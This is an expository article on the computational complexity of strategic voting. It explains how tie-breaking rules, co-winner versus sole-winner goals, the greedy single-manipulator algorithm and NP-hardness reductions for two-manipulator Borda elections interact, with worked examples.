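# Tie-Breaking Rules and the Complexity of Election Manipulation

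## Elections, ties and the manipulation problem

In voting theory, manipulation means casting a ballot that misstates one's preferences in order to get a better result. The term is neutral. It covers, for example, a voter who most prefers a third candidate with no chance of winning but votes for the more acceptable of the two front-runners. Researchers in computational social choice, a field between economics and computer science, study how hard it is to work out which insincere ballot to cast. The difficulty depends on the voting rule, on how many voters act together, and sometimes even on how ties are broken.

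Conitzer and Walsh (2016) give a small example in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*. Three voters choose among a, b and c. The candidate with the most first places wins, and ties go to whoever comes earliest in the alphabet. Voter 1 puts a first, voter 2 puts b first, and voter 3 prefers c to b to a. If voter 3 is honest, all three candidates tie and a wins, which is voter 3's worst outcome. If voter 3 puts b first instead, b wins outright. If the tie went to c instead, voter 3 would have no reason to lie.

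### Ballots, voting rules and tie-breaking rules

A ballot here is a strict ranking of all the candidates. Under a *scoring rule* for m candidates, a list of numbers α₁ ≥ α₂ ≥ … ≥ αₘ fixes how many points a ballot gives to the candidate in each position, and the highest total wins. Four scoring rules come up repeatedly:

| Rule | Points by position (four candidates) | What the ballot a > b > c > d gives |
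|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 1, 0, 0, 0 | one point to a |
| Veto | 1, 1, 1, 0 | one point to everyone except d |
| k-approval, with k = 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | one point each to a and b |
| Borda | 3, 2, 1, 0 | three points to a, two to b, one to c |

Other rules use *pairwise contests*. The contest between a and b compares the number of ballots that rank a above b with the number that rank b above a. The Copeland rule gives a candidate one point for each contest it wins and a set fraction of a point, α, for each contest it ties. Under maximin, a candidate's score is the number of ballots supporting it in its worst contest. Suppose the ballots are a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Then a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by two to one. Every candidate scores 1 under both Copeland and maximin.

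So all three tie, and the Copeland rule as just defined does not produce a single winner. It is a *voting correspondence*, a rule that may return several tied winners. A *tie-breaking rule* then picks one of them. One such rule uses a fixed order, a ranking of the candidates set in advance, and elects the tied candidate who ranks highest. If the order is c, a, b, then c wins. Another rule is a uniform lot, under which each of the three wins with probability one third. In *Ties Matter*, Obraztsova, Elkind and Hazon (2011) define tie-breaking rules broadly enough that the choice may also depend on the ballots, and they call a rule *simple* when it depends only on which candidates are tied.

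The choice of tie-breaking rule can affect how vulnerable an election is to manipulation, which is a separate question from how hard the manipulation is to compute. In a proof about four-candidate Copeland elections where a tied contest earns less than a full point, *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) shows that replacing one tie-breaking rule with another moves a threshold for coalition manipulation from 1/4 to 0, though the paper describes the rule constructed for this as somewhat exotic.

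### The manipulation problem

An instance of the manipulation problem consists of:

- a set of candidates, one of whom is the target candidate p, whom the manipulators want to win (all others are rivals);
- the ballots of the non-manipulators, which are fixed and known;
- the number of manipulators or, if votes carry weights, the weight of each.

The question is whether the manipulators can fill in their ballots so that p wins.

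The problem does not include the manipulators' true preferences. A voter who wants the best attainable result can ask the question once for each candidate, which multiplies the work by at most m. The assumption that manipulators know every other ballot is unrealistic. Conitzer, Sandholm and Lang (2007), in *When Are Elections with Few Candidates Hard to Manipulate?*, defend it by arguing that complete information is a special case of any model of uncertainty, so a problem that is hard with full knowledge stays hard without it. This argument does not extend to easiness results, because an efficient algorithm that needs every ballot may be of little use to someone who has only an opinion poll.

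An election may have a single manipulator or a coalition, and votes may be weighted, as in a shareholder meeting. A vote of weight 5 counts as five identical ballots. *Skating System Unveiled* (Horn, Nüsken and colleagues, 2025), a study of the scoring method used in ballroom dancing, treats the weighted coalition as the general problem. Setting all weights to one gives the unweighted coalition, and then setting the coalition's size to one gives the single manipulator.

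Weights can make manipulation much harder to compute when there are few candidates. Three candidates allow only six rankings. If ten manipulators have equal weight, only the number who cast each ranking matters, so there are 3,003 combinations to check. If their weights all differ, there are 6¹⁰ combinations, about 60 million, and each further manipulator multiplies the number by six. This is why an unweighted coalition always has an efficient method when the number of candidates is fixed and the winner is easy to compute, whereas a weighted coalition may not.

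### Winning alone or winning in a tie

"So that p wins" is ambiguous when the rule can return several winners. The *co-winner goal* requires p to be among the tied winners. The *sole-winner goal*, which most papers call "unique winner", requires p to win with no tie.

Each goal is equivalent to a way of breaking final ties. Let W be the set of tied winners. The co-winner goal is equivalent to breaking ties for p, because p is then elected exactly when p is in W. The sole-winner goal is equivalent to breaking ties against p, because p is then elected exactly when p is the only member of W. A fixed order breaks every final tie for p if p is at the top, and against p if p is at the bottom. In single-winner elections, a fixed order can therefore simulate either goal, as *On Coalitional Manipulation for Multiwinner Elections* (2018) points out.

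Papers differ on which goal they use. Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2011), in *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation*, break ties in favor of the manipulators, "as is common in the literature". Horn and colleagues adopt the sole-winner goal and mention the other only in a footnote. Conitzer and colleagues also count a tie as failure, which they interpret in terms of chance. If ties are decided by lot, p wins a tie with probability at most 1/2, so a coalition that insists on a probability above 2/3 has to avoid ties. Conitzer and Walsh report the usual argument for counting a tie as success, which is that getting p into the tie at least raises its chances under a random draw.

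Switching goals can change the manipulation problem without changing its complexity. In *Coalitional Manipulation for Schulze's Rule*, Gaspers, Kalinowski and colleagues (2013) study a pairwise method used by Debian and the Wikimedia Foundation. They give efficient algorithms for unweighted coalitions of any size under both goals, but argue that the two goals have substantially different conditions for success.

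### Where in the count a tie occurs

The discussion so far concerns ties at the end of the count. Ties can also arise earlier, and the rules "for p" and "against p" may not do much to determine how those ties are broken.

A tie can occur within a pairwise contest, as when two of four voters prefer a to b and two prefer b to a. The Copeland rule gives each candidate α points without choosing between them, and the value of α is part of the voting rule. Maximin needs no such value because it counts each candidate's supporters whether or not the contest is tied. Changing α can change whether the manipulation problem is easy or hard, even if the treatment of final ties stays the same.

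Ties also occur between rounds. Under single transferable vote (STV), also called instant-runoff voting, each round eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places and passes each of that candidate's ballots to the next surviving candidate on it. Suppose p has four first places and a and b have three each. If a is eliminated and its ballots pass to p, p wins by seven to three. If b is eliminated and its ballots pass to a, a wins by six to four. The deciding tie is between a and b, so a rule that breaks ties in p's favour does not resolve it. The same problem affects any rule that eliminates candidates before the final count, such as one in *How Hard Is It to Control an Election by Breaking Ties?* (2013) that eliminates half the candidates by veto and then elects the plurality winner. One solution is parallel-universes tie-breaking, which counts p as a winner if some way of resolving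 all the ties elects it.

### Computational hardness as a protection

Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a voting rule always names one winner, lets each of at least three candidates win under some set of ballots, and is not a dictatorship, then some voter will sometimes gain by voting insincerely. Adding a tie-breaking rule to a voting correspondence does not avoid this result, because the combination also names one winner.

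Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, proposed a different defence. Even if manipulation is always possible in principle, it might take too long to find. They compared this to cryptography, where deciphering should be easy only for those authorised to do it. A good voting rule should likewise make it easy to compute the winner but hard to compute a manipulation. For plurality, Borda, Copeland and maximin, they found that a simple greedy algorithm solves a single manipulator's problem. But they also showed that this problem is NP-complete for a variant of Copeland with a tie-break used in chess tournaments.

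An algorithm is efficient if its number of steps grows at most polynomially with the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed justification of "yes". The manipulation problem is normally in NP, because the manipulators' ballots are the justification and the algorithm can check them by counting the votes. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is at least as hard as everything in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. Nobody has found an efficient general algorithm for any NP-hard problem.

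NP-hardness concerns the worst case. If no efficient general algorithm exists, every algorithm will be slow on some family of elections, but those elections may never occur. Bartholdi and colleagues acknowledged this and added that good heuristics would make their idea less important in practice.

Manipulating STV is NP-hard even for one voter, but computing a manipulation can still be quick in practice. According to *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026), the best exact algorithm for a coalition takes time proportional to m! times the number of voters, where m is the number of candidates. With five candidates, m! is only 120, which a computer can handle easily. Conitzer and Walsh cite experiments in which another algorithm often found manipulations for a single voter quickly with hundreds of candidates. The 2026 paper also cites evidence that the effort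 of constructing a strategic STV ballot can deter voters, which counts in STV's favour. In a small election, though, voters are presumably deterred by the difficulty of working out the ballot themselves, which NP-hardness does not measure.

### Caps and coalition feasibility

Under a scoring rule, the manipulators can all rank p first without hurting p's chances, because moving p to the top of a ballot cannot lower p's score and moves each rival that p passes down one place. This fixes p's final score before the manipulators fill in the rest of their ballots. A rival's *cap* is p's final score minus the points the rival already has from the non-manipulators. It is the most points the manipulators can give that rival without that rival beating p. If any cap is negative, the manipulators cannot succeed. Davies and colleagues call the cap the gap, and define it for ties broken in p's favour.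 If ties go against p and points are whole numbers, each cap is one lower.

Every ballot must assign the complete list of points, so any points the manipulators withhold from one rival go to another. *Coalition feasibility* is the question of whether the manipulators can fill in their ballots so that every rival stays within its cap. For the Borda rule, Davies and colleagues represent this question as a table with one row for each manipulator and one column for each candidate. Each row must contain the numbers 0 to m − 1 once each, and no rival's column may add up to more than its cap.

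For scoring rules, p can win if and only if the coalition can keep every rival within its cap, provided the caps match the way final ties are broken. This equivalence does not carry over as easily to other rules. Under Copeland, what a rival gains from a ballot depends on which other rivals the ballot ranks below it, and on pairwise contests that flip only when enough ballots agree. Under STV, there is no single final score to cap, because a rival that is harmless in the last round may still eliminate p in an earlier one. And if ties are broken uniformly at random, keeping every rival within its cap guarantees p only a chance of winning.

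### What a reduction must prove

Proofs of NP-hardness work by *reduction*, an efficient method for turning any instance of a problem already known to be NP-hard into an election. The proof must show first that the manipulators can make p win if the original instance has a solution, and second that the original instance has a solution if the manipulators can make p win. A method that produced only elections p can win would satisfy the first condition, and one that produced only elections p cannot win would satisfy the second, but in neither case could we use the election to tell whether the original instance has a solution.

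Ties arise in these reductions because many of the convenient source problems require exact sums, while an election only compares totals. A reduction can force exactness with a *tight instance*, in which the rivals' caps add up to exactly the points the manipulators must hand out. If no rival exceeds its cap, every rival must meet it exactly, and the ballots encode a solution. But a rival that meets its cap ties with p. If ties go to p, both directions of the reduction hold. If ties go against p in the same election, the forward direction fails because a solution still yields the same ballots, but p only ties and therefore loses.

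The opposite error is also possible. Suppose the reduction puts p exactly one point ahead of every rival whenever the original instance has a solution, as the sole-winner goal requires. If a tie now counts as success, each rival can gain one more point without beating p. The manipulators may then be able to win with ballots that only nearly solve the original problem, in which case the backward direction fails.

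Researchers can sometimes design a reduction that works whether a tie counts as success or failure. In their proof for maximin with four candidates and weighted votes, Conitzer and colleagues leave each rival one point short of p when a solution exists, and give every manipulator an even weight. The spare point is then of no use to the manipulators, because even weights never add up to an odd number. They note that only one of their proofs depends on counting a tie as failure. When no such adjustment works, the problem's complexity under the new tie-breaking rule is unsettled, because showing that the problem has become easy requires an efficient algorithm, not just a reduction that fails.

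## One voter and a fixed tie-breaking order

The simplest manipulation problem has one manipulator, who knows every other ballot and wants candidate p to win. With m candidates there are m! possible ballots, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ for twenty candidates, so trying them all is infeasible in general. The greedy algorithm of Bartholdi and colleagues avoids this search by filling in a single ballot from the top down without ever revising it.

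### The greedy algorithm

1. Put p first.
2. For the next free place, look for an unplaced rival who could take it without beating p. If there are several, choose any of them.
3. Repeat step 2 until the ballot is full. If no remaining rival can take the next place, stop and report that p cannot win.

In the original version a tie counts as success, so a rival beats p only if its final score exceeds p's.

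Suppose three non-manipulators in a four-candidate Borda election vote a > b > c > p, b > p > c > a and a > p > b > c. These ballots give a and b 6 points each, p 4 and c 2. The manipulator puts p first, which raises p to 7, and must give 2, 1 and 0 points to the three rivals. Giving 2 points to a or b would raise that candidate to 8, so the 2 points must go to c, who reaches only 4. The manipulator can give 1 point to a, whose total of 7 then equals p's. That leaves b last on the ballot, with a total of 6. The finished ballot is p > c > a > b, and p ties with a for first place.

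With m candidates, the algorithm fills at most m places and tests at most m rivals for each, so it runs at most m² tests. For twenty candidates, that is at most 400.

### What the voting rule has to satisfy

Step 2 computes a rival's final score while much of the ballot is still empty. Under Borda, this is possible because the rival's place on the ballot determines its points. Under Copeland and maximin, the score also depends on which candidates the ballot ranks below the rival. These are the candidates the algorithm has not placed yet. Their order is still undecided, so the method works only if that order does not affect the rival's score.

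Bartholdi and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee this. With the other ballots fixed, s(B, x) is the final score of candidate x when the manipulator casts ballot B.

- *Responsiveness*: a candidate with the highest score wins.
- *Monotonicity*: if every candidate below x on ballot B′ is also below x on ballot B, then s(B′, x) ≤ s(B, x).

Conitzer and Walsh explain that monotonicity is enough because reordering the candidates below x leaves the same set below x. The condition therefore applies in both directions, and x's score must be the same before and after the reordering. The score must also be easy to compute for the algorithm to be efficient.

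Every scoring rule meets these conditions, because ranking more candidates below x puts x in a higher place, which never earns fewer points. Under Copeland and maximin, a ballot supports x in exactly those pairwise contests where x faces a candidate ranked lower, so ranking more candidates below x cannot hurt it.

*Strategic Manipulation*, a Harvard lecture (Procaccia, 2021), gives a Copeland example in which a rival's score depends on which candidates the manipulator ranks below it. With the target renamed p, the four non-manipulators vote p > b > c > d > e, b > p > d > e > c, and twice e > c > b > p > d. If the manipulator ranks p first, p beats c, d and e, loses to b, and scores 3. Rival b beats p and d however the manipulator votes, but it is tied 2–2 with both c and e, so the manipulator's vote decides those contests. In second place, b would win both and score 4. Rival c would score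 only 2 in second place, so the manipulator puts c there. In third place, b would score 3 and tie with p, but Procaccia requires p to win alone. The manipulator therefore ranks d third, e fourth and b last, which leaves b with 2 points and no other rival with more, so p wins outright.

A rule can seem to break the conditions and still be easy to manipulate. The Bucklin rule counts first places, then first and second places, and so on, until some candidate has been counted on more than half the ballots. The candidate with the most support at that point wins. Obraztsova (2012) observes in *Essays on the Complexity of Voting Manipulation* that Bucklin lacks the property the greedy algorithm needs but is easy to manipulate. The conditions seem to fail if we score candidates by their support when the count stops, because the stopping point depends on the whole ballot. If we instead compare candidates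 by how early each reaches a majority, and then by their support in that round, the same candidates win and both conditions hold.

### Why a greedy failure means no ballot works

If the algorithm completes the ballot, p wins, because each rival passed the test when the algorithm placed it, and no rival's score has changed since. Bartholdi and colleagues prove that when the algorithm fails, a different choice for second place would not have let it complete the ballot, even though it commits to its choices early.

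Suppose the algorithm gets stuck with a set U of unplaced rivals, and suppose that some other ballot B′ does make p win. Let u be the member of U that B′ ranks highest. Complete the stuck ballot by putting u in the next place and the rest of U below it in any order, and call the result B. Then:

1. s(B, u) ≤ s(B′, u). On B, the only candidates below u are the other members of U, and B′ ranks all of those below u as well.
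2. s(B′, u) ≤ s(B′, p), because p wins under B′.
3. s(B′, p) ≤ s(B, p), because p is first on B, and no ballot can put more candidates below it.

Together these give s(B, u) ≤ s(B, p). So u could have taken the next place without beating p, and the algorithm was not stuck. The argument does not depend on which rivals were placed earlier, so step 2 can choose any rival that passes.

### Adapting the test to a fixed order

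Now suppose a fixed order breaks final ties. As Obraztsova and colleagues point out, only the test in step 2 has to change:

- a rival *below* p in the order can take a place if its score *does not exceed* p's;
- a rival *above* p in the order can take a place only if its score is *strictly less than* p's.

The proof needs a similarly small change. Under B′, p beats u, either on score or through the tie-breaking order. Going from B′ to B cannot raise u's score or lower p's, and the tie-breaking order is fixed. So p still beats u, and u could have taken the next place.

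We can also build the tie-breaking order into the score. Bartholdi and colleagues remark that their theorem covers lexicographic combinations of suitable scores, in which a second score breaks ties in the first. A candidate's position in a fixed order can serve as the second score, since it does not depend on the ballot. When scores are whole numbers, we can multiply each by m and add the number of candidates below that candidate in the order. In the Borda election with the order a, p, b, c, a candidate with 7 points then gets 31 if it is a, 30 if it is p and 29 if it is b. No two candidates can tie on the new score, and its winner is always the candidate the fixed order would elect.

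This works because the manipulator's vote cannot change the order. It does not work for second-order Copeland, where the ballots determine who wins a tie, or for a uniform lot, where a tie gives p only a chance of winning.

So the single manipulator's problem is easy for every scoring rule, for maximin and for Copeland, whichever fixed order breaks the ties. This covers both the co-winner goal and the sole-winner goal, so the choice between them does not affect the complexity here. Papers differ on which goal is standard. Hemaspaandra, Hemaspaandra and Menton (2012), in *Search versus Decision for Election Manipulation Problems*, write that work on manipulation almost always uses the co-winner goal. Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2008), in *A Broader Picture of the Complexity of Strategic Behavior in Multi-Winner Elections*, break ties against the manipulator and call that a standard assumption.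 Obraztsova and Elkind, in *On the Complexity of Voting Manipulation under Randomized Tie-Breaking*, observe more generally that most existing algorithms for finding a manipulative vote work for any fixed order.

For scoring rules, Meir and colleagues use a generalisation of the greedy algorithm that sorts rivals by current score and gives more points to those with lower scores. If a successful ballot gives more points to the stronger of two rivals, swapping the two keeps it successful. The stronger rival gets fewer points than before, and the weaker one gets the points the stronger one had but starts from a lower score, so neither can beat p. Repeating such swaps turns any successful ballot into the sorted one. If two rivals have equal scores and only one is below p in the fixed order, that one should get more points, because it loses a tie with p. Sorting by current score is not enough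 for Copeland or maximin.

### Different answers, same difficulty

In the Borda election, the manipulator must give c the two points under any tie-breaking order. One of a and b then gets the single point and ties with p at 7, while the other stays at 6. The manipulator cannot avoid the tie but can choose which rival ties with p. Moving p down from first place would not help, because p would then have at most 6 points and at least one of a and b would still reach 7.

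Four candidates can stand in 24 different fixed orders, and c's position never matters.

| Position of p in the fixed order | Number of orders | Ballots that elect p |
|---|---|---|
| Above both a and b | 8 | p > c > a > b or p > c > b > a |
| Below a, above b | 4 | p > c > b > a |
| Below b, above a | 4 | p > c > a > b |
| Below both a and b | 8 | none |

The caps give the same result. If ties go to p, a and b can each receive one more point. A rival's cap is one lower if it is above p in the tie-breaking order, so if a and b are both above p, neither can receive a point. But one of them must receive one, so the manipulator cannot keep every rival within its cap.

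The tie-breaking rule therefore changes the answer for this election from yes to no in a third of the orders. It does not change the difficulty of the problem, because the same greedy algorithm handles every order with the same bound on the number of tests. Difficulty here means how the work grows as elections get larger, so it does not apply to a single four-candidate election, where anyone could check all 24 ballots by hand.

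### Making p win and getting a better result

The question so far has been whether the manipulator can make a particular candidate win. In social choice, however, the standard definition of manipulation is getting a result the voter prefers to the one their honest ballot would produce.

The two questions can have different answers. In the Borda election, suppose the fixed order is a, p, b, c and the manipulator's true ranking is p > c > b > a. The honest ballot elects p, who ties with b and is above b in the order, so the manipulator can make p win but cannot gain by lying. The reverse happens in the three-voter plurality election from Conitzer and Walsh, where voter 3 prefers c to b to a. Voter 3 cannot make c win, but can elect b instead of a by voting dishonestly.

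Obraztsova and colleagues explain that an algorithm for the first question also solves the second. The voter runs it for each candidate they prefer to the honest winner, keeping the same fixed order, and casts the ballot that elects their favorite among those who can win. The second question is therefore easy for scoring rules, maximin and Copeland under every fixed order.

For the other direction, Obraztsova gives a method that works for voting rules under which moving the winner up a ballot never makes it lose. The method starts with any ballot that ranks p first. If p wins, the method stops. If some other candidate w wins, the method moves w up to second place, where it still wins, and treats the resulting ballot as the voter's honest ranking. The voter now prefers only p to w, so the voter can get a better result exactly when some ballot makes p win. The method fails under STV because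 moving the winner up can make it lose, so a proof that one question is hard does not directly show that the other is.

A manipulator also needs to find the ballot itself, which can be harder than deciding whether one exists. Hemaspaandra and colleagues show that if factoring large integers is hard, as cryptographers widely believe, then there are voting systems in which an efficient algorithm can decide whether a single manipulator can make p win, but no efficient algorithm can always find the ballot. They had to construct special voting systems to prove this. The rules in this section do not have this problem, because the greedy algorithm returns "yes" only by completing a ballot that works.

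## Two manipulators under the Borda rule

The greedy algorithm solves the problem for one manipulator, so a natural approach for two is to run it twice, which is roughly what a method called Reverse does. Each manipulator in turn puts p first and ranks the rivals in reverse order of their current scores, so that lower-scoring rivals get more points.

Davies and colleagues give an election in which this plan fails. The fixed ballots are c > a > b > p and b > c > a > p, so c has 5 points, b has 4, a has 3 and p has none. Both manipulators will rank p first, which brings p to 6. Under Reverse, the first manipulator votes p > a > b > c, which puts all three rivals on 5. Whichever rival gets 2 points from the other manipulator then finishes on 7 and beats p. But if the manipulators vote p > b > a > c and p > a > c > b, all four candidates finish on 6, and p wins if ties go to p.

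The ballot p > b > a > c gives more points to b than to a, although b started with the higher score. A single manipulator could swap a and b without harm, but here the swap would bring a's total to 7, because a also gets 2 points from the other ballot. Each rival's total depends on both ballots, so neither manipulator can choose well without considering the other's ballot.

Davies and colleagues (2011) and Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger, in *Unweighted Coalitional Manipulation Under the Borda Rule Is NP-Hard* (2011), independently proved that the problem is NP-hard for just two manipulators. Researchers had already settled the question for almost every other prominent rule. *Kemeny Consensus Complexity* (2021) explains that such proofs are difficult to find because a manipulator may cast any ranking, so nearly all the structure of the hard problem has to come from the fixed ballots.

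Both groups count a tie as success, and Betzler and colleagues address the sole-winner goal in a short remark. *A Richer Understanding of the Complexity of Election Systems* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2006) describes this kind of choice as largely a matter of taste, often going back to the field's founding papers. For two manipulators under Borda, the choice also determines whether the simplest version of the proof works.

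### Caps for two ballots

Suppose there are m candidates, and let s(c) be candidate c's score from the fixed ballots. With p first on both manipulators' ballots, p finishes on s(p) + 2(m − 1). If ties go to p, a rival c therefore has a cap of

s(p) + 2(m − 1) − s(c).

If ties go against p, the cap is one lower.

The remaining places on each ballot are worth 0 to m − 2 points, which add up to (m − 1)(m − 2)/2. The two ballots therefore give the rivals a total of (m − 1)(m − 2) points, and the manipulators cannot succeed if the caps add up to less than this.

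A similar limit applies to every group of j rivals. They occupy j different places on each ballot, so they receive at least 0 + 1 + … + (j − 1) points per ballot, or j(j − 1) over both. Betzler and colleagues call an election tight for a group when the group's caps add up to exactly this minimum. The group must then take the last j places on both ballots, and each member must receive exactly its cap.

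Suppose the election is tight for all the rivals together and the caps are those for ties in p's favour. Then p can win only by tying with every rival, and cannot win alone. Let F be p's final score. Each rival starts with F minus its cap, so together they start with (m − 1)F − (m − 1)(m − 2) points. The manipulators give them (m − 1)(m − 2) more, which brings their average to F however the points are distributed. At least one rival must therefore finish with F or more.

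### The permutation-sum problem

Both 2011 papers reduce from the same problem, which Davies and colleagues call Permutation Sum. The input is a list of n whole numbers X₁, …, Xₙ that add up to n(n + 1). The question is whether there are two permutations σ and π of the numbers 1 to n such that σ(i) + π(i) = Xᵢ for every i.

The numbers must total n(n + 1), because each permutation adds up to n(n + 1)/2, though this condition is not sufficient. For n = 4, the list 2, 2, 8, 8 has the right total, but each 2 would need a 1 from both permutations, and each permutation contains only one 1.

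The proof that the problem is hard comes from scheduling theory. In *Minimizing makespan in a two-machine flow shop with delays and unit-time operations*, Yu, Hoogeveen and Lenstra (2004) studied jobs that must pass through two machines, with a delay between machines that varies by job. They proved that finding the shortest schedule is NP-hard even if every operation takes one unit of time, and derived the hardness of a restricted matching problem equivalent to Permutation Sum. A schedule orders the jobs on each of two machines, much as two manipulators each order the rivals.

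### From permutations to ballots

A list of numbers X₁, …, Xₙ can be turned into an election with a candidate p and n rivals, where the fixed ballots put rival i exactly Xᵢ points ahead of p. If a manipulator ranks p first and rival i k places below p, then p gains k points on that rival. The two manipulators' ballots therefore act as permutations σ and π, where σ(i) and π(i) are the number of places rival i is ranked below p on each ballot.

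*Finite Pinwheel Covering* (2026) contains a small matching instance that corresponds to the list 9, 8, 7, 3, 3. These numbers add up to 30, as required for n = 5. As an election, the instance has six candidates, and p gets 10 points from two first places.

| Rival | Lead over p | Places below p on the two ballots | Cap | Points from the two ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9 | 5 and 4 | 1 | 0 + 1 |
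| b | 8 | 3 and 5 | 2 | 2 + 0 |
| c | 7 | 4 and 3 | 3 | 1 + 2 |
| d | 3 | 1 and 2 | 7 | 4 + 3 |
| e | 3 | 2 and 1 | 7 | 3 + 4 |

The manipulators vote p > d > e > b > c > a and p > e > d > c > a > b. Every rival receives exactly its cap and ties with p.

The manipulators can use a solution to Permutation Sum to decide where to place each rival. Over the two ballots, p gains σ(i) + π(i) = Xᵢ points on rival i, which exactly cancels that rival's lead, so p wins if ties are broken in p's favor.

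For the other direction of the reduction, suppose some pair of manipulators' ballots makes p win. We can assume p is first on both. The rivals stand 1 to n places below p on each ballot, so p gains n(n + 1) points on them in total. Their leads also add up to n(n + 1). Since p must gain at least Xᵢ on each rival i, it gains exactly Xᵢ on each. The rivals' places below p on the two ballots are therefore two permutations with the required sums.

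Rival i's cap is 2n − Xᵢ. The Xᵢ sum to n(n + 1), so the n caps sum to 2n² − n(n + 1) = n(n − 1). With m = n + 1 candidates, this is (m − 1)(m − 2), exactly the total points the two manipulators must give the rivals.

This is the main reason the proof assumes that ties go to p. If ties went against p, p would have to gain at least Xᵢ + 1 points on each rival, or n(n + 1) + n in total, but only n(n + 1) are available. The manipulators could then never make p win, even when the permutations exist.

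### The smallest example

The list 4, 4, 4 gives an election with three rivals and two fixed ballots, a > b > c > p and c > b > a > p. These ballots give a, b and c 4 points each and p 0. The manipulators vote p > a > b > c and p > c > b > a, which adds 2 points to each rival's score and 6 to p's, so all four candidates tie on 6.

No other manipulator ballots would make p the sole winner. The scores from four Borda ballots over four candidates total 24 points, so the average score is 6. Since p starts with 0 points and can gain at most 3 from each of the two manipulators, p can reach the average but not exceed it, as a sole winner must.

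This election is easy to manipulate. *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda* (Shen, Tang and Deng, 2020) shows that two manipulators facing two unweighted fixed ballots, as in this election, can always make p win or tie for first place. Each manipulator takes the reverse of a different fixed ballot and moves p to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, so all candidates are tied before p is moved, and moving p up can only help p.

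The same ballots can be used for the sole-winner goal. If p is above last place on either fixed ballot, p is below first place on the reverse of that ballot. Moving p to the top of the reverse gives p at least one more point and gives no rival any, so p wins alone. If p is last on both fixed ballots, p can score at most 2(m − 1), which is the average score, so p cannot win alone. Both goals are therefore easy with two fixed ballots, and their answers differ only when p is last on both.

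### Constructing the fixed ballots

A reduction also needs real ballots that produce the required leads. Davies and colleagues build these ballots in pairs. To raise candidate u relative to the others, they add one ballot that ranks u first, v second and the rest in some order, and another that ranks the rest in the opposite order, followed by u and then v. Together, the two ballots give m points to u, m − 2 to v and m − 1 to everyone else, so u gains one point relative to the others and v loses one. Repeating such pairs produces any required leads, and the number of ballots stays manageable because no number in a solvable list exceeds 2n.

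The published proof always uses the same candidate as v, a *dummy* whose low score keeps it from threatening p. It also adds a rival with a cap of zero, whom both manipulators must rank last. The n rivals that represent the list have caps X₁, …, Xₙ. The lowest places left for them are worth 1 to n points, so they again use up their caps exactly. The dummy must take second place on both ballots, worth n + 1 points each time, and still finishes at least two points behind p. Every rival except the dummy therefore ties with p.

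Betzler and colleagues need only three fixed ballots but many dummies. Let M be the number of rivals, including the dummies. Each fixed ballot ranks p in place 3M/4 and the rivals that represent the list in the top quarter. To give such a rival a cap of g, they choose its places on the three ballots to add up to M/4 + g. Its lead over p is then 9M/4 − (M/4 + g) = 2M − g. The two manipulators rank p first, which gives p 2M points and leaves the rival a cap of g.

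The dummies fill the other places in orders that keep their scores low, so they can take the upper places on the manipulators' ballots without reaching p's score. The rivals that represent the list have to take the last places because, as a group, they have no room for more points than those places give.

The unweighted problem with two manipulators is easy when there are two fixed ballots, so three is the fewest for which it can be hard. Shen and colleagues also show that the problem with two fixed ballots becomes NP-hard once one of them has any fixed weight above 1. For a weight of 2, their proof again uses an average: the rivals that represent the list must average at least the highest score p can reach, so p can win only if all of them tie with p.

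### The one-point repair

To adapt the proof to ties that go against p, we can change the fixed ballots so that p gains one point on every rival that represents the list. The stricter tie-breaking rule lowers each cap by one, and the extra point raises it back. The manipulators then face the same problem as before, but if they succeed, p finishes one point ahead instead of tied.

Adding a dummy candidate d to the smallest example shows how this works. The fixed ballots are a > b > c > d > p and c > b > a > d > p, and the manipulators vote p > d > a > b > c and p > d > c > b > a. All five candidates finish on 8 points. Swapping d and p on one of the fixed ballots raises p to 9 and lowers d to 7.

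| Candidate | Fixed ballots, before the swap | Final score, before | Fixed ballots, after the swap | Final score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c (each) | 6 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| d | 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| p | 0 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Before the swap, when ties went to p, a, b and c each had a cap of 2. Their caps stay the same after the swap, when ties go against p, because p finishes with 9 points and a rival can safely reach only 8. The manipulators cast the same ballots, and p wins alone.

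Betzler and colleagues make the same change in their construction by moving p up one place on the first fixed ballot, from position 3M/4 to position 3M/4 − 1. This moves p past a dummy, because the rivals that represent the list are all much higher up. In the construction of Davies and colleagues, we can instead add one more pair of ballots that raises p and lowers the dummy.

The repair therefore needs a candidate who can give up the point and has room to take high places on the manipulators' ballots without catching p. If every rival represents a number in the list, no such candidate exists and the repair is impossible. It would have to leave p on some score F and all m − 1 rivals on F − 1, for a total of mF − m + 1 points. Each Borda ballot awards m(m − 1)/2 points, so twice the total must be a multiple of m. But 2mF − 2m + 2 is a multiple of m only if m divides 2, so no set of Borda ballots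 can produce those scores with three or more candidates.

Giving p two points on every rival would not help either, because the spare point could break the backward direction of the reduction.

With the repair, the unweighted Borda problem is NP-hard for two manipulators under both the co-winner and the sole-winner goal. The tie-breaking rule changes the fixed ballots in the proof but not the complexity.

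### How unusual the hard elections are

The reductions depend on caps that leave the manipulators no slack, and Betzler and colleagues think real elections are unlikely to have such tight caps for many candidates. They also show that a greedy method finds two ballots that work if, for every j, the j smallest caps add up to at least 1.5 × j(j − 1). No ballots work if, for some j, the j smallest caps add up to less than j(j − 1). The hard elections must lie between these bounds. The same bounds apply to the lower caps used when ties go against p.

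Reverse, the method that failed at the start of this section, needs at most one manipulator more than the minimum. Davies and colleagues improve on it in practice by letting the manipulators pool their points. With two manipulators, each score from 0 to m − 1 is available twice and each candidate gets two scores. They prove that any such distribution can be rearranged into two valid ballots with the same totals, so the manipulators don't have to decide first who gives which points. The difficulty is therefore in meeting the caps.

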